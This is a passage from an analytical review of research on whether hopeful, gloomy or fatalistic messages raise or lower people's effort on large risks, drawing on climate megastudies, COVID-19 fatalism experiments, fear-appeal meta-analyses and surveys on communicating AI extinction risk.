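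Asking people how well they expect to do may change how imagining success affects their performance. Oettingen and Mayer describe an earlier experiment in which people who imagined failing at a set of anagrams did better than people who imagined succeeding, but the result reversed when participants first had to say how well they expected to do. Whether researchers ask about expectations before or after measuring effort could therefore change their results.

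### Mental contrasting

Oettingen's remedy for idle fantasy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine the future they want and then the main obstacle to it. In four experiments, *Self-regulation of goal setting* (2001) found that people who did this became strongly committed to a goal if they expected to reach it and weakly committed if they didn't. People who thought only about the desired future, or only about the present, were moderately committed whether or not they expected to succeed.

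The technique therefore helps people who expect success and leads others to give up. Sevincer, Busatta and Oettingen (2014) count this as an advantage, because people stop wasting time and money on futures they can't reach. Giving up in this way is sensible for most personal wishes but riskier for extinction, where a 1% chance of success may be well worth pursuing. A person who thinks preventing extinction is nearly hopeless might do better to apply the technique to a goal within reach, such as finishing a study or getting one safety rule adopted.

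Mental contrasting can also start from something people fear. In *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005) had people imagine a bad future and then the good things in the present that stand in its way. Commitment again matched people's expectations of success. A message about extinction could use this method by describing the disaster and then the treaties, institutions or research that help prevent it. A sad mood may encourage mental contrasting. Oettingen and Schwörer (2013), in *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change*, cite six studies in which, without being prompted, people in a sad mood used it more than people in a happy or neutral mood.

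Researchers often combine mental contrasting with "if-then" plans for dealing with the obstacle. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 24 studies of the combination and found that it improved how well people reached their goals by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced this to 0.24. The two largest studies, which included almost 14,000 of the 15,907 participants, found improvements of only 0.09 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero.

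The pooled studies didn't confirm that expectations matter. The improvement was 0.48 in studies where people had lower expectations and 0.30 where they had higher ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But only nine studies reported expectations, and even the "low" groups were above the midpoint of the scale, so the comparison has little bearing on someone who thinks humanity is almost certain to fail.

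### Expecting the worst

Some people seem to work better when they expect to fail. Norem and Cantor call this defensive pessimism in *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*. These people set low expectations before a test or another situation that threatens their self-esteem, which makes doing badly hurt less. An experiment in the companion paper *Defensive pessimism* (1986) suggested that low expectations can also keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating, so that they can use it as a reason to prepare.

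Cheering up defensive pessimists may do harm. Kappes and Oettingen cite an experiment in which defensive pessimists put less effort into getting to know someone, and did it less well, when they had imagined the meeting going smoothly than when they had imagined it going badly. In another, people who imagined a perfect game of darts scored lower than people who imagined missing and correcting their aim. This was true of optimists too, so rehearsing how to recover from mistakes may help people whatever their outlook.

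Like the doctor, a defensive pessimist isn't a fatalist. The message "we will probably fail unless we prepare" should suit a student who expects to fail an exam and revises all weekend, but "nothing we do will help" takes away her reason to prepare. It is less clear that the strategy carries over to extinction, which doesn't test anyone's ability and has no date to prepare for.

### Expectations about other people

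Preventing extinction takes many people, so what each expects from the others matters as well. Suppose eleven villages depend on a dam that will hold if at least six of them send workers to repair it. Your village makes the difference only if exactly five of the other ten send workers. If each of those ten has an independent 50% chance of sending workers, the probability that exactly five do is about 25%. If each has a 90% chance, the probability falls to 0.15%, because the others will almost certainly save the dam without you. If each has a 10% chance, it is also 0.15%, because the dam will almost certainly fail even if you help.

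The first extreme leads to free riding, in which people leave the work to others, and the second leads to giving up. Giving up is more stable. If every village expects the rest to stay at home, none has a reason to send workers, so they all do stay at home. If every village relies on the others, the dam also goes unrepaired, but anyone who notices in time has a reason to start work. A public message is risky because it changes what each person expects everyone else to do.

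Not every problem has a threshold like the dam's. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that people avoid emitting reduces warming a little, even if others do nothing. Many people also help out of fairness when they see others helping, so confidence that others will help would raise their effort rather than lower it.

In a contest, the other side's effort works against yours. Suppose the campaigner's bill has opponents, and each side's lobbying moves the log-odds of its passing by the same amount in opposite directions. Lobbying then has the most effect when the vote is close. Campaigners who are far behind gain little by trying harder, so they may cut back, and their opponents can relax too. News that the vote is closer than anyone thought could make both sides work harder and leave the odds unchanged. This matters for disputes over policy and for races between companies or countries, but not for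 preventing an asteroid impact, where there is no opponent who might also work harder.

### Predictions to test

The theories disagree partly because "hopeful" can describe either a message that things will probably turn out well or a message that people can prevent a bad outcome. Almost every theory predicts less effort after a message that it is too late, so an experiment that compares only that message with a neutral one can't show which theory is right. Reassurance is a better test, because expectancy-value theory predicts that it will increase effort and several others predict the opposite.

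| Theory | "It will probably turn out well" | "It could go badly, but we can prevent it" | "It is too late, whatever we do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model with log-odds | More effort if it moves the estimate towards 50%, less if it moves it away | More | None |
| Expectancy-value theory | More | More | Less |
| Learned helplessness | No clear prediction | More, especially from people who have had some control before | Less, perhaps on other problems too |
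| Fear-appeal models | Less, because the threat seems small | More | Less, and in Witte's model some people also deny the danger |
| Complacency | Less | Little change, unless people hear it as reassurance | No clear prediction |
| Positive fantasies and mental contrasting | Less, if people only enjoy the thought of success | More, if they think about the obstacles and expect to overcome them | Less, if they think about the obstacles |
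| Defensive pessimism | Less from people who use worry to prepare | More from the same people | Less, because preparing seems pointless |
| Free riding and giving up | Less, if people expect others to do the work | More, if their own part could be decisive | Less, because others will probably stop too |
| Contests | Less from the side that is ahead | More, if the contest looks close | Less from the side that is behind |

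## Experiments that measured work, money or time

Two very large experiments have tested how messages about the threat of climate change, and about what people can do, affect behaviour that takes time or money. The first, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 messages among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The gloomiest message made people more willing to spread information about climate change but less willing to do a boring task that paid for trees. The experiment doesn't show that gloom makes people give up.

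### Screening numbers to plant trees

The researchers collected ideas from other behavioural scientists and chose 11. They randomly assigned each participant to one of these or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Participants then rated nine policies and four statements about climate change, and said whether they would share a post on social media.

The tree-planting task came last. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to find every one with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. For each page they finished, up to a limit of eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. Participants could stop at any time without penalty. The project planted 333,333 trees.

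Completing pages measured effort rather than intention, because each page took time and participants could not merely claim to have done it. The researchers told everyone beforehand that planting trees was one of the best ways to combat climate change.

People who received the gloomy message rated their emotions about the climate, such as hope, fear and helplessness, before and after the message. They looked at pictures and read that the climate was changing faster, and would do more damage, than scientists had thought. They also read that readers who worried mainly about melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

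Another group read that there was still "a window of opportunity" if people came together to demand systemic change. The examples of effective collective action included the recovery of the ozone layer and protests that led five American governors to plan a network for charging electric cars. A third group saw a flier that invited them to join others in reducing emissions, then answered 15 questions about it. A fourth wrote a letter telling a child, who would read it in about 2055, what they had done to protect the planet. None of the 11 messages said that it was too late.

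### Results by outcome

The table shows the largest gain on each outcome, with a range that has a 94% chance of containing the true value, given the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome | Largest gain over the control group | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 2.3% (1.6 to 2.9), from making it feel closer to home | None overall |
| Support for climate policies | 2.6% (2.0 to 3.2), from the letter to a child | None overall, but a fall among people who doubted climate change |
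| Willingness to share a post | 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6), from the gloomy message | The largest gain |
| Pages of the number task | None | A fall |

At least four messages lowered tree planting: the gloomy one, the one that made climate change feel closer, the flier and the letter. The message about effective collective action didn't raise it.

The flier's failure is surprising because Vlasceanu and colleagues adapted it from experiments in which similar invitations increased charitable giving and reduced the use of paper towels in public toilets. In a linked study, academics and members of the public forecast how the messages would affect Americans. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting well compared with simple rules such as "nothing will have any effect".

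The researchers report the rise in sharing as a number, but give the size of the fall in tree planting only in a chart and a supplement. Two figures in the article allow a rough estimate. In the control group, 53.1% of people finished all eight pages, compared with 50.7% of the whole sample. If the 12 groups were about equal in size, 50.5% of those who received a message finished, which is 2.6 percentage points below the control group, give or take about 1.5 points for chance. If only four messages were responsible, they would have lowered the share by about 7 points on average. A fall of between 3 and 7 points is therefore a reasonable guess for the gloomy message, though these figures don't show its effect separately from the others.

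The eight-page limit also makes the task better at detecting a drop in effort than a rise. About half the participants reached the limit, so a message that made them keener could not have raised their total, while one that made them less keen could still have lowered it. The researchers' model allows for the large number of people who reached the limit, but it can only estimate how many pages they would have done without one.

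Vlasceanu and colleagues also offer an online tool for finding effects in particular groups. For example, a message that appealed to national loyalty raised tree planting by 35% in the Gambia. But the Gambian sample had only 527 people, or about 44 for each message. There are also 693 such comparisons across the 11 messages and 63 countries, and about 35 of them would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so a campaigner in the Gambia should treat the 35% as an idea to test.

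### The time each message took

The messages that lowered tree planting also took the longest. The control group had to spend only ten seconds on a passage from Dickens, while the letter writers had up to three minutes to write and the flier came with 15 questions. The researchers had told participants to expect a survey of about 15 minutes, so anyone who had set aside that much time and spent several minutes on a message had less left for screening numbers.

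When the researchers adjusted for time, some messages still lowered tree planting, but five now raised it. One of the five told people how many others in their country regarded climate change as an emergency. In the article's discussion, the researchers cite this message as an extreme example of failure because it reduced tree planting before the adjustment.

Adjusting for the time people spent is not fully reliable either, because the researchers didn't randomly assign it. A patient person may read slowly and also screen more numbers, while a distracted person may take just as long because they are watching television. Comparing people who took the same time can therefore introduce new differences between the groups. Giving the control group a text as long as the messages would have been better.

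The researchers analysed only 59,440 of the 83,927 people who completed the study: those who passed two attention checks and a practice page. The second check and the practice page came after the message, so a long or upsetting message could have changed who passed. The researchers accept that excluding people risks some bias.

### Whether the gloomy readers felt helpless

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest several explanations for the fall in tree planting. One is that messages about the consequences of climate change made an individual act seem futile, as the theory of learned helplessness predicts. Members of the team were less cautious in a Scientific American opinion article, *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, where they wrote that gloomy messages can "induce helplessness, discouraging individual-level action".

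The results give some reason to doubt that people planted fewer trees because they felt action was useless. The letter and the flier also lowered tree planting, and neither was gloomy. For the letter, people were asked to describe their own efforts to protect the planet, and the flier said that others would work alongside them. It is hard to see why either would make people feel that action was useless, but both did take a lot of time.

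The result for sharing is also hard to reconcile with fatalism. The post that participants could share recommended giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three and called this an easy way to fight climate change. People who had just concluded that nothing would help had little reason to share that advice. Participants may have wanted to share it because they were alarmed rather than fatalistic.

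The message described a terrible threat without saying whether action could reduce it, and the task instructions then told everyone that planting trees would help, so the message wasn't designed to make people fatalists. In Witte's model of fear appeals, a serious threat followed by an effective response should increase effort. If the emotional content caused the fall, the result is a problem for that model and for campaigners who use fear, but if lost time caused it, the result is little evidence for or against any of the theories.

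*The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* (Doell, Todorova and colleagues, 2024) makes the data public, so others could check, for example, whether the people whose helplessness rose most after the gloomy message planted the fewest trees. Finding this pattern would show only a correlation, but not finding it would count against the explanation.

Correlations in this experiment are a poor guide to the messages' effects. In every group, people who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees, but the letter, which raised support the most, lowered tree planting. People who care about the climate probably do more of both, and a message that shifts their answers by two or three points needn't change how long they will work.

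The researchers use the same correlations to argue against another explanation, that sharing a post or endorsing a policy made people feel they had done enough. The correlations are weak evidence against this explanation, because committed people could plant more trees than others even if sharing a post led each of them to plant fewer than they otherwise would have.

### Letters to politicians and donations

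The second experiment avoided several of these problems. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 people in the United States. The control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots, which took about as long as the messages. Most of the opportunities to act came in random order.

The researchers could observe behaviour directly in two of the measures. Participants could write a letter about climate change, which the researchers delivered to a politician who represented the participant. They could also divide $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation, and the researchers carried out the choices of 100 people picked at random. The other measures were promises, such as committing to join a march, or self-reported actions, such as signing a petition.

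The most relevant message combined collective efficacy with emotional benefits. Participants read about successful campaigns. For example, they read that a campaign by the Sunrise Movement, a group of climate activists, had advanced climate policy through a major American law. They also read that taking action would make them happier and help them connect with others. This is close to the message that things could go badly but people can prevent it, with a personal reward added.

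| Measure | Most effective message | Gain over the control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Public awareness (newsletters, sharing a video, promises to march or talk to others) | Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 10 points (8 to 12) |
| Political action (petitions, letters, promises to support candidates) | Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 6 points (4 to 8) |
| Financial action (donations, promises to change banks) | Keeping American nature pure and sacred | 6 points (4 to 9) |
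| Letters alone | Protecting the American way of life | From 41% of people to about 47% (44% to 50%) |
| Donations alone | Keeping American nature pure and sacred | 70 cents out of $10 (40 cents to $1) |

The efficacy message ranked first for public awareness and political action, but not for letters or donations, the two observed behaviours. Those increased most after appeals to patriotism and purity, which have little to do with how likely success is. So the experiment shows that a short message can increase real action, but its best evidence for hope comes mainly from measures that required little or no effort or money.

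Even the observed behaviour took little money or effort. The researchers carried out the choices of only 100 winners among more than 31,000 participants, so each person had about a 1 in 300 chance of being selected. Giving away an extra 70 cents therefore cost about a fifth of a cent on average. The researchers had also promised to double the donations if at least half of the participants gave $5 or more, so some people may have given because they expected others to. They counted brief or dismissive letters as long as the letters expressed a clear opinion. The patriotic message did about as well when they counted only letters in favour of climate action.

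Goldwert and colleagues also tried to find out why the efficacy message worked. In follow-up experiments, efficacy and positive emotion had a larger effect together than either had alone. Another analysis suggested that stronger belief in efficacy explained most of the effect. However, participants in the main experiment rated their efficacy only after they had signed, donated or written. Writing to a politician may well make someone feel more effective, so the analysis can't show which came first.

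A message that paired a frightening description of climate change with possible solutions did less well than the efficacy message. This suggests that fear adds little once people know what they can do, although the messages differed in other ways too, such as the frightening one's emphasis on injustice. No group read a purely gloomy message or was told that action was useless, so the experiment provides no direct evidence on despair.

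The second experiment helps to explain the tree-planting result. Both experiments used the letter to a child. The letter lowered tree planting when the control group only read a short passage, but it increased financial action when the control group watched a video of similar length. Goldwert and colleagues also found that people did less of whatever came later in the survey, and the tree-planting task always came last. These findings suggest that lost time and tiredness account for much of the fall in tree planting, though trees and donations are different outcomes and the second experiment took place in only one country.

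The results varied by political party. Most messages had little effect on Republicans, but the appeal to purity raised their financial action by 7 points. Dropout rates differed between messages. When Goldwert and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out, some of the weaker effects were no longer statistically significant, but the effects of the efficacy and purity messages remained significant.

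*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another recent paper, reports that feedback about people's carbon footprints did not motivate them. This result is less useful for judging effort because, according to Goldwert and colleagues, the experiment measured only intentions.

### From one session to years of work

Goldwert and colleagues invited everyone back after two weeks and found no difference between the control group and any other group. Only about a quarter returned, which the researchers say was too few to detect lasting effects. That is true for the weaker messages, but the efficacy message had first produced an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, and about 450 people per group is enough to detect an effect of that size more than 95% of the time. Unless the people who returned were unusual, that effect had probably shrunk by the time of the follow-up.

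Someone who works on preventing pandemics or nuclear war may hear gloomy forecasts every week for years. The effects might add up, or the person might get used to them, and we can't learn which from an experiment with a single message. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public taking an online survey, while people who work on a long-term problem have already decided that it deserves their time. In the first experiment, more than half of the messages reduced tree planting regardless of how strongly people already believed in climate change, but believing in a problem is much less of a commitment than working on it.

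The tree-planting task also let people see the results of their effort, which most long-term work doesn't. Each finished page earned one tree, and a picture showed participants how many they had earned. If the newer account of learned helplessness is right, this experience of control should protect people from becoming passive. A researcher who spends ten years trying to lower the risk of extinction may never find out whether her work helped, so gloom could reduce her effort more than the experiment suggests. But her salary, colleagues and deadlines may keep her working when she feels hopeless.

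To test fatalism directly, researchers would give all participants the same frightening description of a problem and change only the ending. One group would read that people can still prevent the worst, another that nothing anyone does will make a difference, and a third would read an unrelated ending of the same length. Participants would then immediately do a task measuring effort, with no limit low enough for half of them to reach. The researchers would have to choose a problem for which neither ending about prevention was obviously false, and tell the second group the truth afterwards.

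An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or fewer than 5,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Both existing experiments had more than 1,600 people for each message. Following the same people for a year would be much harder, since Goldwert and colleagues lost three-quarters of their participants in two weeks.

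## Experiments that measured intentions and support

Unlike the two large experiments on effort, a few smaller ones included a message that action was useless. They measured participants' beliefs and plans but did not include a task that required effort. The closest test of fatalism took place at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans who read that the virus was unstoppable became slightly more fatalistic, but on average they supported social distancing as much as people who had read nothing.

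### Calling COVID-19 unstoppable

For *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hayes and Clerk (2021) recruited 1,025 people in the United States online on 27 March 2020 and analysed responses from the 851 who passed their checks. Two groups read opinion pieces that opened with the same frightening description of COVID-19 as an invisible killer still spreading after nearly two weeks of social distancing.

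In the fatalistic version, the writer said that a vaccine was 18 to 24 months away and asked whether people would really keep their distance for that long. He called the virus unstoppable and said he would rather let it run its course. In the optimistic version, he pointed to China and South Korea as evidence that distancing works. He said this would buy time for a vaccine and that he was willing to do his part. A third group read nothing.

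Participants then rated 16 statements about fatalism, such as "There is no effective way to stop covid-19 from spreading", and 11 about their support for measures against the virus. Most of the 11 described plans, such as staying isolated for as long as necessary. The table gives the difference between each message and no message, in standard deviations.

| | Fatalistic message | Optimistic message |
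|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | +0.17 | −0.22 |
| Support for measures against the virus | 0.00 | +0.21 |

With about 280 people in each group, the estimated effect of zero has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so the fatalistic message could have reduced support a little. Average support was 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so it had plenty of room to fall.

The comparison with no message can't isolate the effect of the fatalistic ending, however, because the frightening opening may have raised support while the ending lowered it. Comparing the two messages avoids this problem because they had the same opening. Support was about 0.21 standard deviations lower after the fatalistic ending than after the optimistic one. The ending therefore affected support, but the experiment can't show whether the optimistic ending raised it or the fatalistic one lowered it.

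The endings differed in more than fatalism. One writer wanted to let the virus spread, while the other appealed to people's sense of togetherness. A reader could have been persuaded that two years of distancing wasn't worth it while still believing it would work.

### Estimating the effect of fatalism itself

Hayes and Clerk suggest that the fatalistic message had two opposite effects on support for distancing. They estimate that it lowered support by 0.13 points by making people more fatalistic, and raised it by the same amount in some other way. Some readers may have resented being told to give up and supported distancing more strongly as a result. The researchers looked for personality traits that would predict this reaction and found none.

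The figure of 0.13 is the product of two numbers. The message raised fatalism by about 0.18 points, and people who scored a point higher on fatalism scored about 0.73 points lower on support:

0.18 × (−0.73) = −0.13

The 95% interval for this estimate runs from −0.27 to just above zero, so the estimate is uncertain even if the method is sound. The same calculation for the optimistic message gives a gain of 0.17 points, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.30.

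A more basic problem with the method is that the 0.73 is only a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign fatalism. They did randomly assign the messages, so the 0.18 is the effect of a message. Someone who hated lockdowns because they had lost their job might have said that lockdowns don't work. In that case, opposition to the measures would have produced the fatalism.

If only half of the correlation comes from fatalism reducing support, the loss of 0.13 becomes about 0.07. The opposite effect must also shrink to about 0.07, because the two add up to the overall effect of zero. If none of the correlation comes from fatalism reducing support, both effects disappear, and there is no sign that anyone reacted against the message.

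The two questionnaires also overlapped. The fatalism scale included the item "Social distancing is NOT a good way to fight covid-19", and the support scale included one about supporting lockdowns to reduce the spread of the virus. People who agree with the first will usually disagree with the second, whatever they think about fate. This helps explain the strong correlation between the scales (−0.78).

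In China, the correlation was the opposite. Wang (2024), in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, surveyed 460 people in June 2022 and 450 in December. Fatalists were more likely to support the government's strict "zero-COVID" policy and less likely to support relaxing it, although Wang had expected them to want it relaxed.

Different definitions of fatalism may explain this. Wang defined it as the belief that catching a disease and dying from it are hard to avoid. Someone who believes this about a virus that is already spreading has a good reason to want the government to keep it out of their city. Most of the American questions were about whether people's own actions made a difference. Someone who is fatalistic about personal precautions can still believe in government action, so a campaign to build support for a treaty may not need to convince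 people that they can do much alone.

The American experiment also measured emotions. After the researchers controlled for other negative emotions, more fatalistic people were slightly more depressed (correlation 0.12) but slightly less afraid (−0.10). This fits the idea that giving up on a threat can bring some relief. The optimistic message made people feel less secure, by 0.21 standard deviations, but increased their support for distancing. Hayes and Clerk think it may have made readers more watchful about their health. It may also have reminded them that they had something to do.

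### When a higher estimate makes people less careful

People may also become less careful after seeing a number, even if nobody tells them the situation is hopeless. In *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment that randomly assigned 3,610 people in the United States and Britain to see a high expert estimate of how infectious the virus was, a low one, or neither.

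Most participants initially thought the virus was far more infectious than the experts did, and they partly corrected their estimates after learning the experts' figures. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to practise social distancing. The researchers call this the "fatalism effect".

It seems odd at first, since a more infectious virus is more dangerous. But the benefit of a precaution depends on how much it changes the risk. Suppose someone goes out 20 times a month and is thinking of cutting this to 10. If each outing carries the same independent chance of infection, the risks over the month are:

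| Chance of infection per outing | Risk with 20 outings | Risk with 10 outings | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| 10% | 87.8% | 65.1% | 22.7 |
| 30% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 2.7 |

Someone who revises the chance from 1% to 10% has more reason to stay at home, but someone who revises it from 10% to 30% has less, because they will almost certainly catch the virus either way. People whose initial estimates were far above the experts' are more likely to be in the second case, so the finding makes sense for them.

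The same reasoning applies to estimates of extinction if effort adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of survival. Raising someone's estimate from 1% to 20% should then make them think effort is worth more, and raising it from 80% to 99% should make them think it is worth less. So an experiment that raised everyone's estimate could find no average effect even if each person responded strongly.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlation between fatalism and support, but there is still some doubt about why the effect occurred. People who hear that a virus spreads very easily may conclude that everyone will soon have caught it, or that the authorities have lost control, and either belief could make them less willing to stay at home. The experiment also measured willingness rather than actual behaviour.

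### Good and bad news about the climate

Studies of climate messages have seemingly conflicting findings about hope, partly because researchers call messages with different claims "optimistic". The optimistic COVID-19 message told people that their actions worked, while the one Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* told people that things were already improving.

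One experiment drew on the news that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014. Some commentators thought that news of progress might encourage a public tired of gloom. The researchers gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Compared with people who read the pessimistic message, those who read the optimistic one felt less at risk from climate change and less distressed. They were also less motivated to do something about it, and felt no more able to make a difference.

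Theories of complacency and the fear-appeal models both predict this pattern. In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions were associated with strong motivation to act, while hope was much more weakly associated with motivation. The survey can't show what causes motivation, but its results are consistent with the experiment's. Neither study tests fatalism, because slow progress on emissions is bad news that still leaves people something to do.

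The experiment had too few participants to measure small effects reliably. With about 144 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, which is larger than any effect in the COVID-19 experiment. Small experiments that find a difference tend to overestimate its size, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Another team ran three experiments that varied only the ending of a climate appeal. In the first, 200 Americans read the same text with either a hopeful or a gloomy ending. In the second, 449 people watched a video that differed only in its last six seconds, and then read the end of the written appeal. The gloomy ending still allowed for the possibility of turning things around.

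On a scale from 0 to 7, people rated the risk from global warming at 5.66 after the gloomy text and 5.20 after the hopeful one. For the video, the ratings were 5.56 and 5.17. Each difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference for the text narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, while the difference for the video met it. People also found the gloomy endings more emotionally intense.

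The third experiment added an ending that said it was too late. A nationally representative sample of 1,115 Americans saw one of the three endings and rated the statement "I believe my actions have an influence on climate change" on a four-point scale. The three groups' average ratings were almost identical. Based on the published statistics, they differed by at most about 0.06 points.

If people had believed the fatalistic ending, their ratings should have fallen. They may not have believed it, or may barely have noticed how it differed from the gloomy one. On a scale where higher numbers meant a more positive ending, people rated the "too late" ending 2.98 on average, the gloomy ending 3.36 and the hopeful ending 4.52. The gap between the two negative endings was much smaller than the gap between the gloomy and hopeful ones. A few fatalistic lines at the end of an appeal may not make people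 fatalists, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen to people who did become fatalists.

The researchers drew a more positive conclusion about gloom, estimating that the negative endings raised people's belief that their actions mattered by about 0.1 points through emotion. They multiplied the endings' effect on emotion by the association between emotion and that belief. Hayes and Clerk used the same method for fatalism, and it has the same weakness here. People who care about the climate probably feel more when they watch a video about it and also think that their actions matter more. Since the endings made no difference overall, the safer conclusion is that they changed people's emotions but not their belief in action.

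The climate results therefore conflict less than they seem to. News that a problem is getting better can make people less willing to work on it, and a gloomy ending can make the problem seem more serious. Neither result is a reason to avoid telling people that action works.

### What decades of fear appeals show

Health researchers have long studied frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals improved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, compared with weaker messages or none. The effect was about 0.43 when the message included a statement that the recommended action works or that people can carry it out, and about 0.21 when it did not.

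That supports the prediction that fear works better when people can see something to do. But the studies with efficacy statements may also have differed from the rest in the disease they covered, the action they recommended, or other ways, so the statements may not explain the whole difference.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. This is evidence against Witte's model, which predicts that people who see a threat but no way to avoid it will reject the message. However, leaving out a statement of efficacy is different from telling people that nothing works. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would help. People know much less about how to prevent an engineered pandemic, so the same omission might matter more there.

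*Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a stricter review, gives Witte's model more support. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's efficacy and then measured behaviour. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Few experiments met these conditions, so the result is less certain than Tannenbaum and colleagues' average, but it comes from a more direct test.

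Fear appeals also worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for ones they have to repeat. The average effect may therefore not apply to work on extinction risk, which can take a whole career.

### Messages about AI

Studies of AI messages have mostly measured which dangers worry people, and much less often whether hopelessness discourages them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

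Jobs came first and children also did well, while existential risk had the lowest average score. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". But in the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

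The method is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose, but it doesn't measure how well any of them works. If 45% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 40% would sign after reading about extinction, the extinction message could still rank last despite being almost as effective. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, with no actual petition to sign.

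People rated job loss as the theme most likely to make them act, but it may help a political campaign less than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a reason for political action, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. The other two averaged about zero, meaning people chose them as most persuasive about as often as least persuasive. A different set of messages about extinction might have ranked higher, particularly if some had explained what people could do about the danger.

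Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, were looking for ways to mobilise the public to press for AI regulation, including rules that would reduce the risk of extinction. They aren't trying to play down that risk, which makes their result somewhat more credible, but the result also supports the campaign strategy they argue for, which is built around jobs and children. They acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence for their explanations of the poor score, such as people's reluctance to think about death.

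They also discuss a possible counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they say influenced public opinion and policy. They think nuclear war was easier to imagine because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, and it suggests that the difficulty may come from the danger's unfamiliarity rather than its size.

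People's estimates of the danger can change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event that included a talk on existential risk from AI and a two-sided conversation. The median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more.

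The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public. Some may also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. The audience rated the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded", so someone could answer 70% without being fatalistic if they believed that regulation would greatly reduce the danger. But the survey measured beliefs and priorities, not whether the people whose estimates rose went on to do more or less about the risk.

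A randomised experiment would avoid some of these problems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one that mainly tested whether people's views change when writers describe AI systems in human terms. The researchers added a "Doomsday" group, which read articles about severe, large-scale risks to society, to check that a single reading session could shift views at all. They asked all participants about their views before and after reading.

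This design can measure how alarming articles change opinions about AI, but neither it nor the other AI studies can separate the effect of danger from the effect of hopelessness. The advice to avoid "doom" in messages about AI therefore rests mostly on research about other subjects and on a ranking of topics that included extinction, jobs and children.

### From intentions to action

People often fail to do what they intend. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. Intentions changed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

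If the same ratio held for the optimistic COVID-19 message, its gain of 0.21 in support would correspond to a gain of about 0.11 in behaviour. An experiment would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, roughly four times as many as Hayes and Clerk had.

The ratio is an average and may not hold for a different kind of problem. Many of the actions that psychologists study, such as exercising or using sunscreen, are under one person's control, but joining a campaign against nuclear weapons depends on a campaign existing and other people taking part. In the 63-country climate experiment, writing a letter to a child moved support and effort in opposite directions, although the time spent writing may explain the difference.

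People also express intentions more readily when doing so requires no sacrifice. On the day of the COVID-19 experiment, many Americans were already under orders to stay at home, so planning to isolate required little extra sacrifice. Saying that AI risk should be a global priority requires even less. In a stronger test, researchers would ask people a few weeks later what they had done and check their answers against observable behavior, such as donations or attendance at meetings.

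## Surveys and first-hand accounts of hope, despair and action

Researchers mostly rely on surveys and interviews to learn what keeps people working on a problem for years, because a fifteen-minute experiment can't show this. Some people who work on the risk of extinction from AI have also published accounts of how they cope. Surveys generally find that people who hope others will act on climate change do more about it themselves, or say they would. It is harder to tell whether the hope caused the action or resulted from it.

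### Constructive and false hope

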